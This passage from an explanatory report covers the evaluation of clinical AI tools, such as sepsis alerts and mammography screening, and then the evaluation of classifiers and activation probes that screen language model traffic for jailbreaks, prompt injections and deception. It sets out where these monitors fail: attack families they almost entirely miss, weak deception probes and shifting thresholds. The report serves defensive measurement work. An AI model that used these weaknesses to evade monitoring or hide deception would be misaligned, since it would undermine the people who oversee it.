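The silent run should have two stages. The hospital chooses a threshold in the first stage, then checks in the second whether that threshold still catches the expected share of cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points takes around 370 sepsis cases. The three Boston-area hospitals had 1,049 cases in 11 weeks, so each stage would take them about four weeks. A hospital with ten cases a week would need about nine months per stage. Even the Boston-area hospitals would need well over a year to reach the same precision for patients under 34, so a hospital may have to go live with a wide margin of error for this group and keep counting cases afterwards.

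The hospital should also report the results in terms its staff can use, such as the number of alerts per day. In Boston, the threshold of 25 would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, of whom eight or nine went on to develop sepsis. If alerts are counted for each ward and hour, with the muting rule switched on, managers can compare them with the number of nurses available. They can also see whether one threshold works for all patients. At Mass General Brigham, the best balance between sensitivity and false alarms came at a score of 9 for all patients together but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

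The most useful comparison is with what doctors do without the model. Ostermayer and colleagues argue that no test can prove an alert's value unless it includes how clinicians perform without it. A silent run provides this, because the time of each order shows when doctors recognised sepsis without help. The hospital can count how many patients the model would have flagged before anyone ordered a culture, antibiotics or a lactate test, and how many hours earlier. If the model would have flagged very few patients first, the hospital has good reason not to switch the alerts on, whatever the AUC.

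## Measuring what happens when people act on the output

A silent run can show that a model would have flagged patients before their doctors noticed anything wrong, but not that those patients would have done better, because nobody acted on the scores. An alert helps a patient only if someone sees it in time, believes it, and starts the right treatment sooner than they otherwise would have, and if the earlier treatment works.

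### From a correct score to a better outcome

Fewer patients remain after each step. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, 150 of whom would die under usual care, and then switches on a model with a sensitivity of 80%. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the patients remaining from the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
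| The score crosses the threshold | 80% | 800 |
| The alert comes before doctors have recognised the sepsis | 40% | 320 |
| Someone sees the alert | 90% | 288 |
| That person believes it | 50% | 144 |
| The right treatment starts sooner as a result | 75% | 108 |
| The earlier treatment prevents a death | 5% | about 5 |

The model flags 800 patients but prevents only about five of the 150 deaths. A model that caught every case would prevent about seven. If staff believed 75% of the correct alerts they saw instead of 50%, the original model would prevent eight.

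The steps also affect one another. The hospitals could lower the threshold to raise sensitivity to 90%, but this would cause more false alarms. If staff then believed only 40% of the correct alerts, the expected number of deaths prevented would fall from 5.4 to 4.9.

False alarms can harm patients too. Suppose the model scores 50,000 patients, 49,000 of whom don't have sepsis. With a false positive rate of 10%, it raises 4,900 false alarms. If staff treat 5% of these patients, 245 people get drugs they don't need, and if they treat 20%, 980 people do. A hospital therefore needs to measure how often staff accept correct alerts separately from how often they accept false ones, because an overall acceptance rate mixes the two.

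In the Houston study of Epic's model, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. At Duke, staff had learned to dismiss the pop-up sepsis alerts from an older system because there were so many, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The developers of the newer system, Sepsis Watch, therefore sent its alerts to rapid response nurses, who informed the doctors.

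Even a doctor who knows that a patient has sepsis may not choose the best treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians decided how to support the circulation of patients described in written cases. Without AI advice, they made the optimal choice in 106 of 225 decisions (47%). The researchers deliberately used complex cases, so the share is probably higher for ordinary patients.

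### Watching a system at work in Thai clinics

Watching staff use a system is an inexpensive way to find out where patients drop out. Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the images to a specialist, who checked for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The result could take ten weeks. Google's deep learning system could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

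Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. To avoid mistakes, the developers had designed it to reject poor images. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

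This rule can send more healthy people to a specialist than false positives do. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them need a specialist, and the system rejects the images of 200 people, at the same rate for the sick and the healthy. For the other 800, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It sends 36 healthy people to a specialist because of a false positive and 180 because of a poor image. An AUC calculated only from the images the system accepted leaves out those 180.

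The slow internet connection was another obstacle. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

The researchers changed the procedure based on what they saw. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so the clinics no longer automatically referred all of these patients. The visits also revealed benefits that an accuracy test would miss. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that the doctors "don't believe us," so some nurses hoped to use the results to back up their own readings.

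This kind of study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the system led to more or fewer people losing their sight. Google employees also ran this one on a Google product, although they published plenty of unflattering findings. At around the same time, Google took part in a prospective study of the system's accuracy within Thailand's national screening programme. According to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 79% of the people the system flagged had the disease, against 76% for retina specialists, and 95.5% of the people it cleared were free of it, against 92.4%. Those are good results, but they only measure the accuracy of the readings, and a patient with a correct positive result also has to reach a specialist and get treatment.

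### Believing correct advice and doubting wrong advice

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

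The AI product in the previous study didn't exist, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of a real system, in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without its help. The system was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake.

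Pathologists agreed with a wrong output from the system 93 times. In 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. The system's help turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones. Cases that an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too, so agreement with a wrong output is poor evidence that the output caused the error.

Harmful changes were also few partly because the system was rarely wrong. In the 120 cases it got wrong, pathologists working without it had the right answer in at most 39, and they abandoned that answer in 12 of them, nearly a third. If the system made four times as many errors at another hospital and pathologists relied on it as much, it would turn about 0.9% of all diagnoses from right to wrong, instead of 0.2%.

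Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Bhargav Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* reports that three of the six cases contained these errors, and that the group given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the other group. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the groups differed by an average of about 23 percentage points on those cases.

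However, the comparison group got correct advice, so the gap between the groups includes the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. A hospital deciding whether to offer the tool at all would also need results from a third group that worked without AI.

A warning beside each answer may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, which again gave wrong advice on three. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored significantly higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

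Another idea is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who had to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made them miss more patients who needed treatment and treat more who didn't. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage overall, but clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. This effect appeared only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice.

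A possible explanation is that some clinicians take the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient is fine. This matters for the rule-in and rule-out thresholds described earlier, which leave the uncertain cases to a doctor. A hospital should measure how well doctors judge those cases, because it can't assume they will do as well as they did before the system arrived.

### Comparing patients before and after

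Studies of reliance measure decisions, usually ones that put no real patient at risk. The simplest way to measure outcomes is to compare patients before and after a hospital switches a system on. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) does this for two emergency departments in a children's health system between January 2021 and April 2024. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted staff to meet briefly about the child.

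| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Sepsis patients who went to intensive care | 87% | 84% |
| Sepsis patients who died within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

The model ranked patients less well than its vendor had reported, yet care became faster. Children received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 31.8 minutes. The gain for antibiotics had borderline statistical significance. A hospital that had rejected the model over its accuracy would have missed these improvements, though the staff meetings may account for much of them.

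The 1.4-percentage-point fall in the death rate could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of 0.7. The study would have needed about 8,100 sepsis cases in each period to reliably detect a real fall from 6% to 5%.

The two groups of patients may also differ, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. The share of visits counted as sepsis rose by about a fifth after the alerts began. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alerts prevented no deaths. Deaths from sepsis per 100,000 visits barely changed, from 17 to 16. The pandemic was also receding during those years, and that may have changed which children came to the emergency department.

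### A randomised trial of mammography screening

Randomisation deals with this problem by assigning patients at random to be assessed with or without the system's help. The largest example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system called Transpara determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and also helped them look for cancers.

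Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

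| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this goal.

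Some reports went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* claims that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but it is based on about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and its confidence interval includes a rise of 18%. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* also reports 27% fewer aggressive cancers. The AI group had 43 of these and the other group had 59, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

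The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it should also be interpreted with care. Screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, calculated from the published figures. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so those 76 additional cancers would have raised it to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had not changed. Many of the women with these additional cancers probably benefited from an earlier diagnosis. But some may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them, and finding those also raises sensitivity.

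Even with these reservations, the evidence favours the system. Earlier results from the trial, which Femtech Insider cites, showed that it cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. The programme saved that time without more false alarms, and probably without many more missed cancers. The results apply to one product in one country, and a programme that uses only one reader per mammogram would have no second reading to save. The trial also has not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

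### How few products have such evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 devices to a trial. Of these 34, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Three trials measured the process of care, and only three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

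The review describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective. Radiology had the widest gap between devices and trials, with 1,059 devices and three trials.

The team's search probably missed some studies. The software collected trial numbers from the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device, which are unlikely to mention trials that began later. Some summaries were not available in full. A second search of PubMed combined the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", which misses papers that don't name the product in their abstract.

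MASAI shows how this can happen. The abstract of its final results doesn't mention Transpara, its manufacturer, or any of the listed outcome words. Those results came out after the cutoff date, but the trial had been running since 2021, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite one of its earlier papers. Their table, however, contains no single-country trial from outside the United States, so even if Transpara is among the 1,357 devices, the search apparently did not link it to MASAI. Interval cancers might not have met the review's definition of a patient-centred outcome anyway.

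The true number of devices with outcome evidence is therefore probably higher than three. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten, there would be only about 30, or 2% of the total. Evidence of accuracy is much more common. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them.

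### Does every tool need a trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues think the FDA should require much more evidence. They propose tests on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. They point out that a new drug needs clinical trials before it reaches the market, while most AI devices only have to be "substantially equivalent" to an existing device.

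Cost is the most obvious objection. In the example at the start of this section, the alert reduced deaths from 15% to about 14.5%. A trial would need about 68,000 sepsis patients in each group to detect that reliably. At the rate the three Boston-area hospitals in the earlier study saw sepsis, the trial would take about 27 years. A trial with 2,000 patients could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%, and would have little chance of finding differences between subgroups. The proposed minimum would be expensive for manufacturers and still too small to evaluate many alarms.

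Software also changes quickly, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Some tools carry little risk, such as software that measures the size of an organ on a scan for a radiologist to check. The review did not sort devices by risk or by how much a doctor supervises them, so it can't show how many of the 1,323 devices without a registered trial needed one.

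These are good reasons not to require an outcome trial for every tool. They are weaker when a system replaces a human check, as in MASAI, or when it leads doctors to give a treatment with serious side effects. In those cases a mistake can reach the patient directly, and nobody can predict how staff will respond from an accuracy test. For other tools, a developer can combine accuracy results with separate evidence about the later steps, as Metz suggested for the levels of efficacy in radiology.

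A simulation can test whether clinicians rely too much on a system without putting patients at risk. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used simulated consultations to test whether a voice-based assistant improved diagnoses and whether clinicians relied on it too much. Such a study should include a group without AI, and enough wrong advice to show how often clinicians reject it. The weakness of simulation is that people may be more or less careful when they know that no real patient is involved.

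After the silent run, a hospital can randomise the alerts. The model scores everyone, but staff see alerts only for randomly chosen patients, or only on some wards. The main outcome can be an earlier step, such as prompt treatment, instead of death. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour takes about 770 patients in total, which the Boston-area hospitals would see in eight weeks. With that outcome, the hospital also needs good evidence from elsewhere that earlier antibiotics help patients like these, and it should still count deaths and unnecessary prescriptions in case of serious harm.

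If a trial randomises by patient, nurses who see alerts for some patients may watch the others more closely too, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising by ward avoids most of this but needs more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar illnesses and the same staff. A hospital that wants the alerts on every ward eventually can switch them on ward by ward in random order. The wards still waiting provide a comparison from the same months, which the study of children with sepsis didn't have.

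These designs also make updates easier to handle. If a new version changes only the scores, the hospital can repeat the silent run and compare how many patients each version would have flagged before their doctors did. If it changes what staff see, such as the wording of the alert or the explanation beside it, the hospital also needs to repeat the simulation. A hospital that withholds alerts for a small random share of patients can keep measuring their effect through each update, as long as the benefit is uncertain enough to justify withholding the alerts.

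## Screening language model traffic for misuse

A company that runs a popular language model may handle millions of requests a day. Nearly all are harmless, and staff can look into only a tiny share, so the company uses classifiers to pick out which requests to block or review. At this scale, a classifier with an excellent AUC can still raise more false alarms than staff could check.

Some of these classifiers read the user's message and others read the model's answer. They look for requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model do something it would normally refuse), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf). A company can also use a second language model to judge each message. Probes are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that instead score a model's activations, the numbers it computes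 internally as it processes text. Researchers train probes to detect deception as well as misuse, because a lie can look like an honest answer.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on internal detectors of this kind commonly summarise their performance by AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. A company cannot tell from either measure how many attacks it will catch at a false positive rate it can tolerate.

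### False alarms among ten million requests

Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The table is for a sensitivity of 80%, which gives 800 correct alarms a day.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 44% |
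| 0.008% | 800 | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the company would need about 420 people working eight-hour shifts to check the alarms, if each alarm took two minutes. At a rate of 0.008%, where half of the alarms are correct, it would need about seven.

This difference has little effect on AUC. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that catches 80% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1% then has an AUC of 0.987, and one that catches 80% at 0.008% has an AUC of 0.9995. The AUCs differ by only about 0.01, but the first detector raises 99,990 false alarms a day and the second raises 800. A partial AUC would show the difference clearly only if it were limited to very low false positive rates.

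The false positive rate a company can accept depends on what it does with flagged requests. If the company blocks them, a rate of 1% means refusing one harmless request in 100. If the company sends them to a slower, more accurate classifier, 1% may be workable, because the second classifier has to process only about 100,000 requests. But to reduce the false alarms to 800, the second classifier must clear 99.2% of the harmless requests it receives while still catching the harmful ones. Those harmless requests are likely to be harder than average to classify, since the first classifier has already wrongly flagged them.

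### How many harmless examples a test needs

A test set with few harmless examples can't measure rates this low. If a detector's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless examples is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero false alarms in 30,000 examples therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.01% on the false alarm rate, so the company could still face 1,000 false alarms a day. To rule out a rate above 0.008%, the detector would have to process about 37,500 harmless examples without a false alarm. Even a detector with half that rate would raise at least one false alarm in that test 78% of the time, so a realistic test needs many more examples.

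Research test sets are often much smaller. Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages. Zero false alarms among 500 would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.6%, or about 60,000 false alarms a day at 10 million messages a day. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does not report sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, where a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

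A company can get around part of this problem by running a detector on its own traffic for a few days without acting on the flags. Because almost every request is harmless, the detector's false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the share of all requests it flags. That share would therefore give a good upper limit without anyone labelling a request. Sensitivity is much harder to measure this way, because the 200 harmful requests missed each day would be scattered among nearly 10 million that the detector didn't flag.

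### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The harmless examples must also resemble what real users write. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use internal signals and a simpler one that uses only the text, on four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to real users' prompts.

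One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false positive rate on real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. In the second collection of real prompts, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but by the paper's calculation chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the team set its threshold on an equally small sample of real prompts, so the kind of prompt used to set the threshold mattered more than the number.

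Setting the thresholds on real prompts reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity. With the Dolly threshold, a linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of attacks, averaged over 12 families of jailbreak, but flagged 20% of real users' prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught about 70% of attacks and flagged 4% of real users' prompts. A developer who reported 95% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate would be combining two figures that do not occur together on real traffic.

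*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar spread in false positive rates between kinds of harmless text. At one threshold, a probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly texts and 17.4% of Enron emails. At those rates, the company with 10 million requests a day would get about 40,000 or 1.7 million false alarms a day.

A threshold set on one kind of text can also flag less than intended on another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for four detectors to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then tested them on 778 harmless documents such as emails. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the documents, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5% and 2.7%, and a language model acting as a judge flagged only 0.1%. The judge had an AUC of 0.909 on one type of prompt injection but missed 80.5% of the attacks. Because it flagged so few harmless documents, a lower threshold might have caught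 many more attacks with an acceptable number of false alarms.

### Low sensitivity behind a high AUC

AUC is a poor guide to sensitivity when few false alarms are acceptable, even if the threshold is set on the right traffic. The table shows results for three of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors on Llama-3, averaged over the 12 families, with thresholds set using real prompts.

| Detector | AUC | Sensitivity at a 1% target | Sensitivity at a 5% target |
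|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

At the 1% false positive target, the detectors rank in the reverse of their order by AUC. The team had to adapt GradSafe to this model, so the table isn't a fair comparison of products, but it shows how badly AUC can mislead someone choosing between them. The linear probe's 41.6% was the best result for any internal detector on any of the four models, and the 1% target allows 125 times as many false positives as a rate of 0.008%.

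The averages also hide attack families that a detector almost entirely misses. For one family on Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a target false-positive rate of 5%. With the same AUC, it would have caught about 72% if the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had formed two bell curves of equal width. Instead, the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, and flagging 38 of the 500 harmless prompts rather than 27 would have caught every attack. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the same family but caught only one attack in 500.

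Developers can give a detector examples of a family it misses, but this may make it worse at detecting other families. When Tehabsim and colleagues added such examples to MTK's reference data for Llama-3, MTK's sensitivity to that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average sensitivity to the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47% to 10%, and MTK also became worse at detecting the added family. Developers therefore need to measure sensitivity to every family again after each update.

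MTK's results also depend on a random seed, which determines, among other things, its reference prompts. The seeds in its published configuration gave the highest average AUC of about 50 runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds. However they chose them, the best of about 50 runs overstates the AUC a new user should expect, just as the best of 20 models did in the earlier example.

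Deception probes have so far done worse. Bajwa and Poesio trained five on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested them on two kinds of deception that were not in the training data. Four of the five had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72, and the other had 0.57. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive answers. If the scores followed bell curves, a probe with an AUC of 0.70 would catch about 6%, so the low catch rates are mainly due to weak ranking. The exact percentages are uncertain because the threshold depended on only about four of the 398 honest answers. Larger models may be easier to monitor. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probe on a model with 70 billion parameters that reached an AUC of 0.964 on the larger of the two tests, where their best probe reached 0.706.

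All of these sensitivities are measured on attempts, which are a proxy for harm. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automatic grader had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. In Biswas's tests, about two in five prompt injections changed what a target model did, and the detectors caught successful attacks at about the same rate as failed ones. A detector that catches 80% of attempts might therefore prevent a larger or smaller share of the harm.

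### Holding out whole data sets

Developers usually build these classifiers from many public data sets and test them on held-out examples from the same sources. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, compared this with a harder test. He used 18 data sets with about 105,000 examples in total. He left out one data set at a time, trained probes on the rest, and tested them on the one left out.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the test data set was left out of the probe's training. Across four models from three families, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for a single data set could also depend heavily on the model, and the detection rate for one collection of attacks on AI agents was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with a small Qwen model.

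A probe can often classify a message correctly by recognising which data set it came from, without detecting anything malicious, much as the X-ray model relied on chest drains. After Fomin merged two similar data sets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. Another classifier could identify the source data set from the activations with 89% accuracy, or with 97% accuracy from features that a second network had extracted from them. Based on the published counts, about 98% of the pairs of attacks and harmless texts used to calculate the AUC come from two different data sets, so recognising data sets could raise the AUC a great deal.

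The evidence that performance dropped is stronger than the evidence for how much. Fomin calculated the AUC of 0.912 by pooling scores from 17 versions of the probe, each trained with a different data set left out. Pooling can itself lower an AUC, as in the earlier example of two groups. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on all six data sets that had an official test split, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their sources did not eliminate the drop.

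Fomin also tested released detectors on the same collection. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4% of about 41,000 harmless examples, though that rate is still 50 times as high as 0.008%. It caught 49% of jailbreaks and 37% of prompt injections hidden in other text. Llama Guard, also from Meta, caught 97% of openly harmful requests and 27% of those injections, with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

A language model used as a judge can be just as hard to summarise in one figure. Across four wordings of the question, its sensitivity to hidden prompt injections ranged from 11% to 93% and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. A company that buys such a judge therefore needs results for the exact wording it will use.

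### Calibration on attacks alone

A detector's score can also mislead if an application treats it as the probability of an attack. Biswas points out that the usual calibration error would hardly reveal this, because harmless messages dominate it. If a detector confidently misses $m$ attacks among $N$ messages, those misses add at most $m/N$ to the error. With one attack in 10,000 messages, a detector that scored every message 0 would miss every attack but have a calibration error of only 0.0001.

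His clearest example is the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, tested on 60 prompt injections and 778 harmless documents. Its calibration error was 0.062 on the full set and 0.907 on the attacks alone. The second figure is the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, so their average score was about 0.09. An application that took 0.09 to mean "probably safe" would trust most of these attacks.

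Prompt Guard's error of 0.907 on the attacks alone shows that it gave them low scores, not that it was poorly calibrated in the usual sense. About 7% of the test messages were attacks, so a detector that gave every message a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. A detector can still catch attacks with low scores if its threshold is lower. With a threshold of 0.004, Prompt Guard caught 47 of the 60 attacks but also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

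The same caution applies to severity, which Biswas defines as the average of one minus the score over the attacks a detector misses. A missed attack must score below the threshold, and the three released detectors had thresholds of 0.028 or less, so their severity had to be at least 0.97. High severity is therefore little evidence that these three miss attacks "with near-certainty", as Biswas concludes of all the detectors because severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Operators would learn more from the full distribution of attack scores, with the threshold marked.

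### Auditing a whole model

AUC also appears in tests that score whole models instead of messages. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models where no labelled safety test exists. An auditor model questions the target model in a set of scenarios, and a judge model grades each conversation. The average grade becomes a safety score from 0 to 100.

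To check that the scores reflect safety, the team compared ordinary models with copies that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. They audited each version ten times at each of three model sizes. With the largest auditor and judge they could run locally, the AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00, and it was at least 0.89 with every combination of auditor and judge they considered reliable. Ten audits of each version make 100 pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 means two pairs were in the wrong order.

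This is good evidence that the tool can detect a drastic change, but buyers usually have to choose between ordinary models. A stronger auditor can make the test worse for that purpose. GPT-5, used as the auditor, pushed every model harder, lowered the scores of both kinds, and almost eliminated the differences between the ordinary models.

AUC may not reveal that an auditor's scores fail to distinguish between ordinary models. Suppose one auditor gives two ordinary models scores of 70 and 50, and gives their altered copies 20. A stronger auditor might give both ordinary models 25 and the copies 5. The AUC for telling ordinary models from altered ones would be 1 with either auditor, but only the first auditor's scores could help a buyer choose between the ordinary models. The stronger auditor is still better for discovering how a model fails. Buyers should compare scores only when they come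 from the same auditor, judge and scenarios.

A near-perfect AUC for the audit also doesn't mean that any model passed it. In a comparison of models for Norwegian public services, the best model averaged 43.7 out of 100 and received the most severe grade in 15.3% of scenarios.

### Testing whether a signal exists

AUC is the better measure when a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry any information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses it for this reason and leaves strict limits on false positives to future work. The researchers trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four other kinds. These are the results for a logistic regression probe on an early layer of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

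| What the model lied about | AUC | Sensitivity at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself | 0.76 | 91% |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 8% |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 96% |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 1% |

Judged by sensitivity alone, the second and fourth tests look like the same failure. But an AUC of 0.14 means that honest answers outscored lies in 86% of pairs, so the probe separated the two groups in the wrong direction. Someone who looked only at the 1% sensitivity might conclude that there was nothing to detect. The 96% sensitivity in the third test is also less impressive given the AUC of 0.64, because a probe with that AUC can reach 96% only by flagging at least about a third of the honest answers.

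When Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe for each kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question, the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. This suggests that there is some signal even where the other probes failed. But the signal may not be about lying, because a probe trained within one data set can use any difference between its honest and deceptive examples.

Bajwa and Poesio reduced this risk in one test by giving the model word-for-word identical answers that were honest in one situation and deceptive in another. Four of their five probes had AUCs above 0.95. With only 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, the test was far too small to measure sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate, but it did show that the probes' scores did not depend only on the wording of the answers. The instructions before the answers still differed, so the probes may have detected some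 other feature of the situation.

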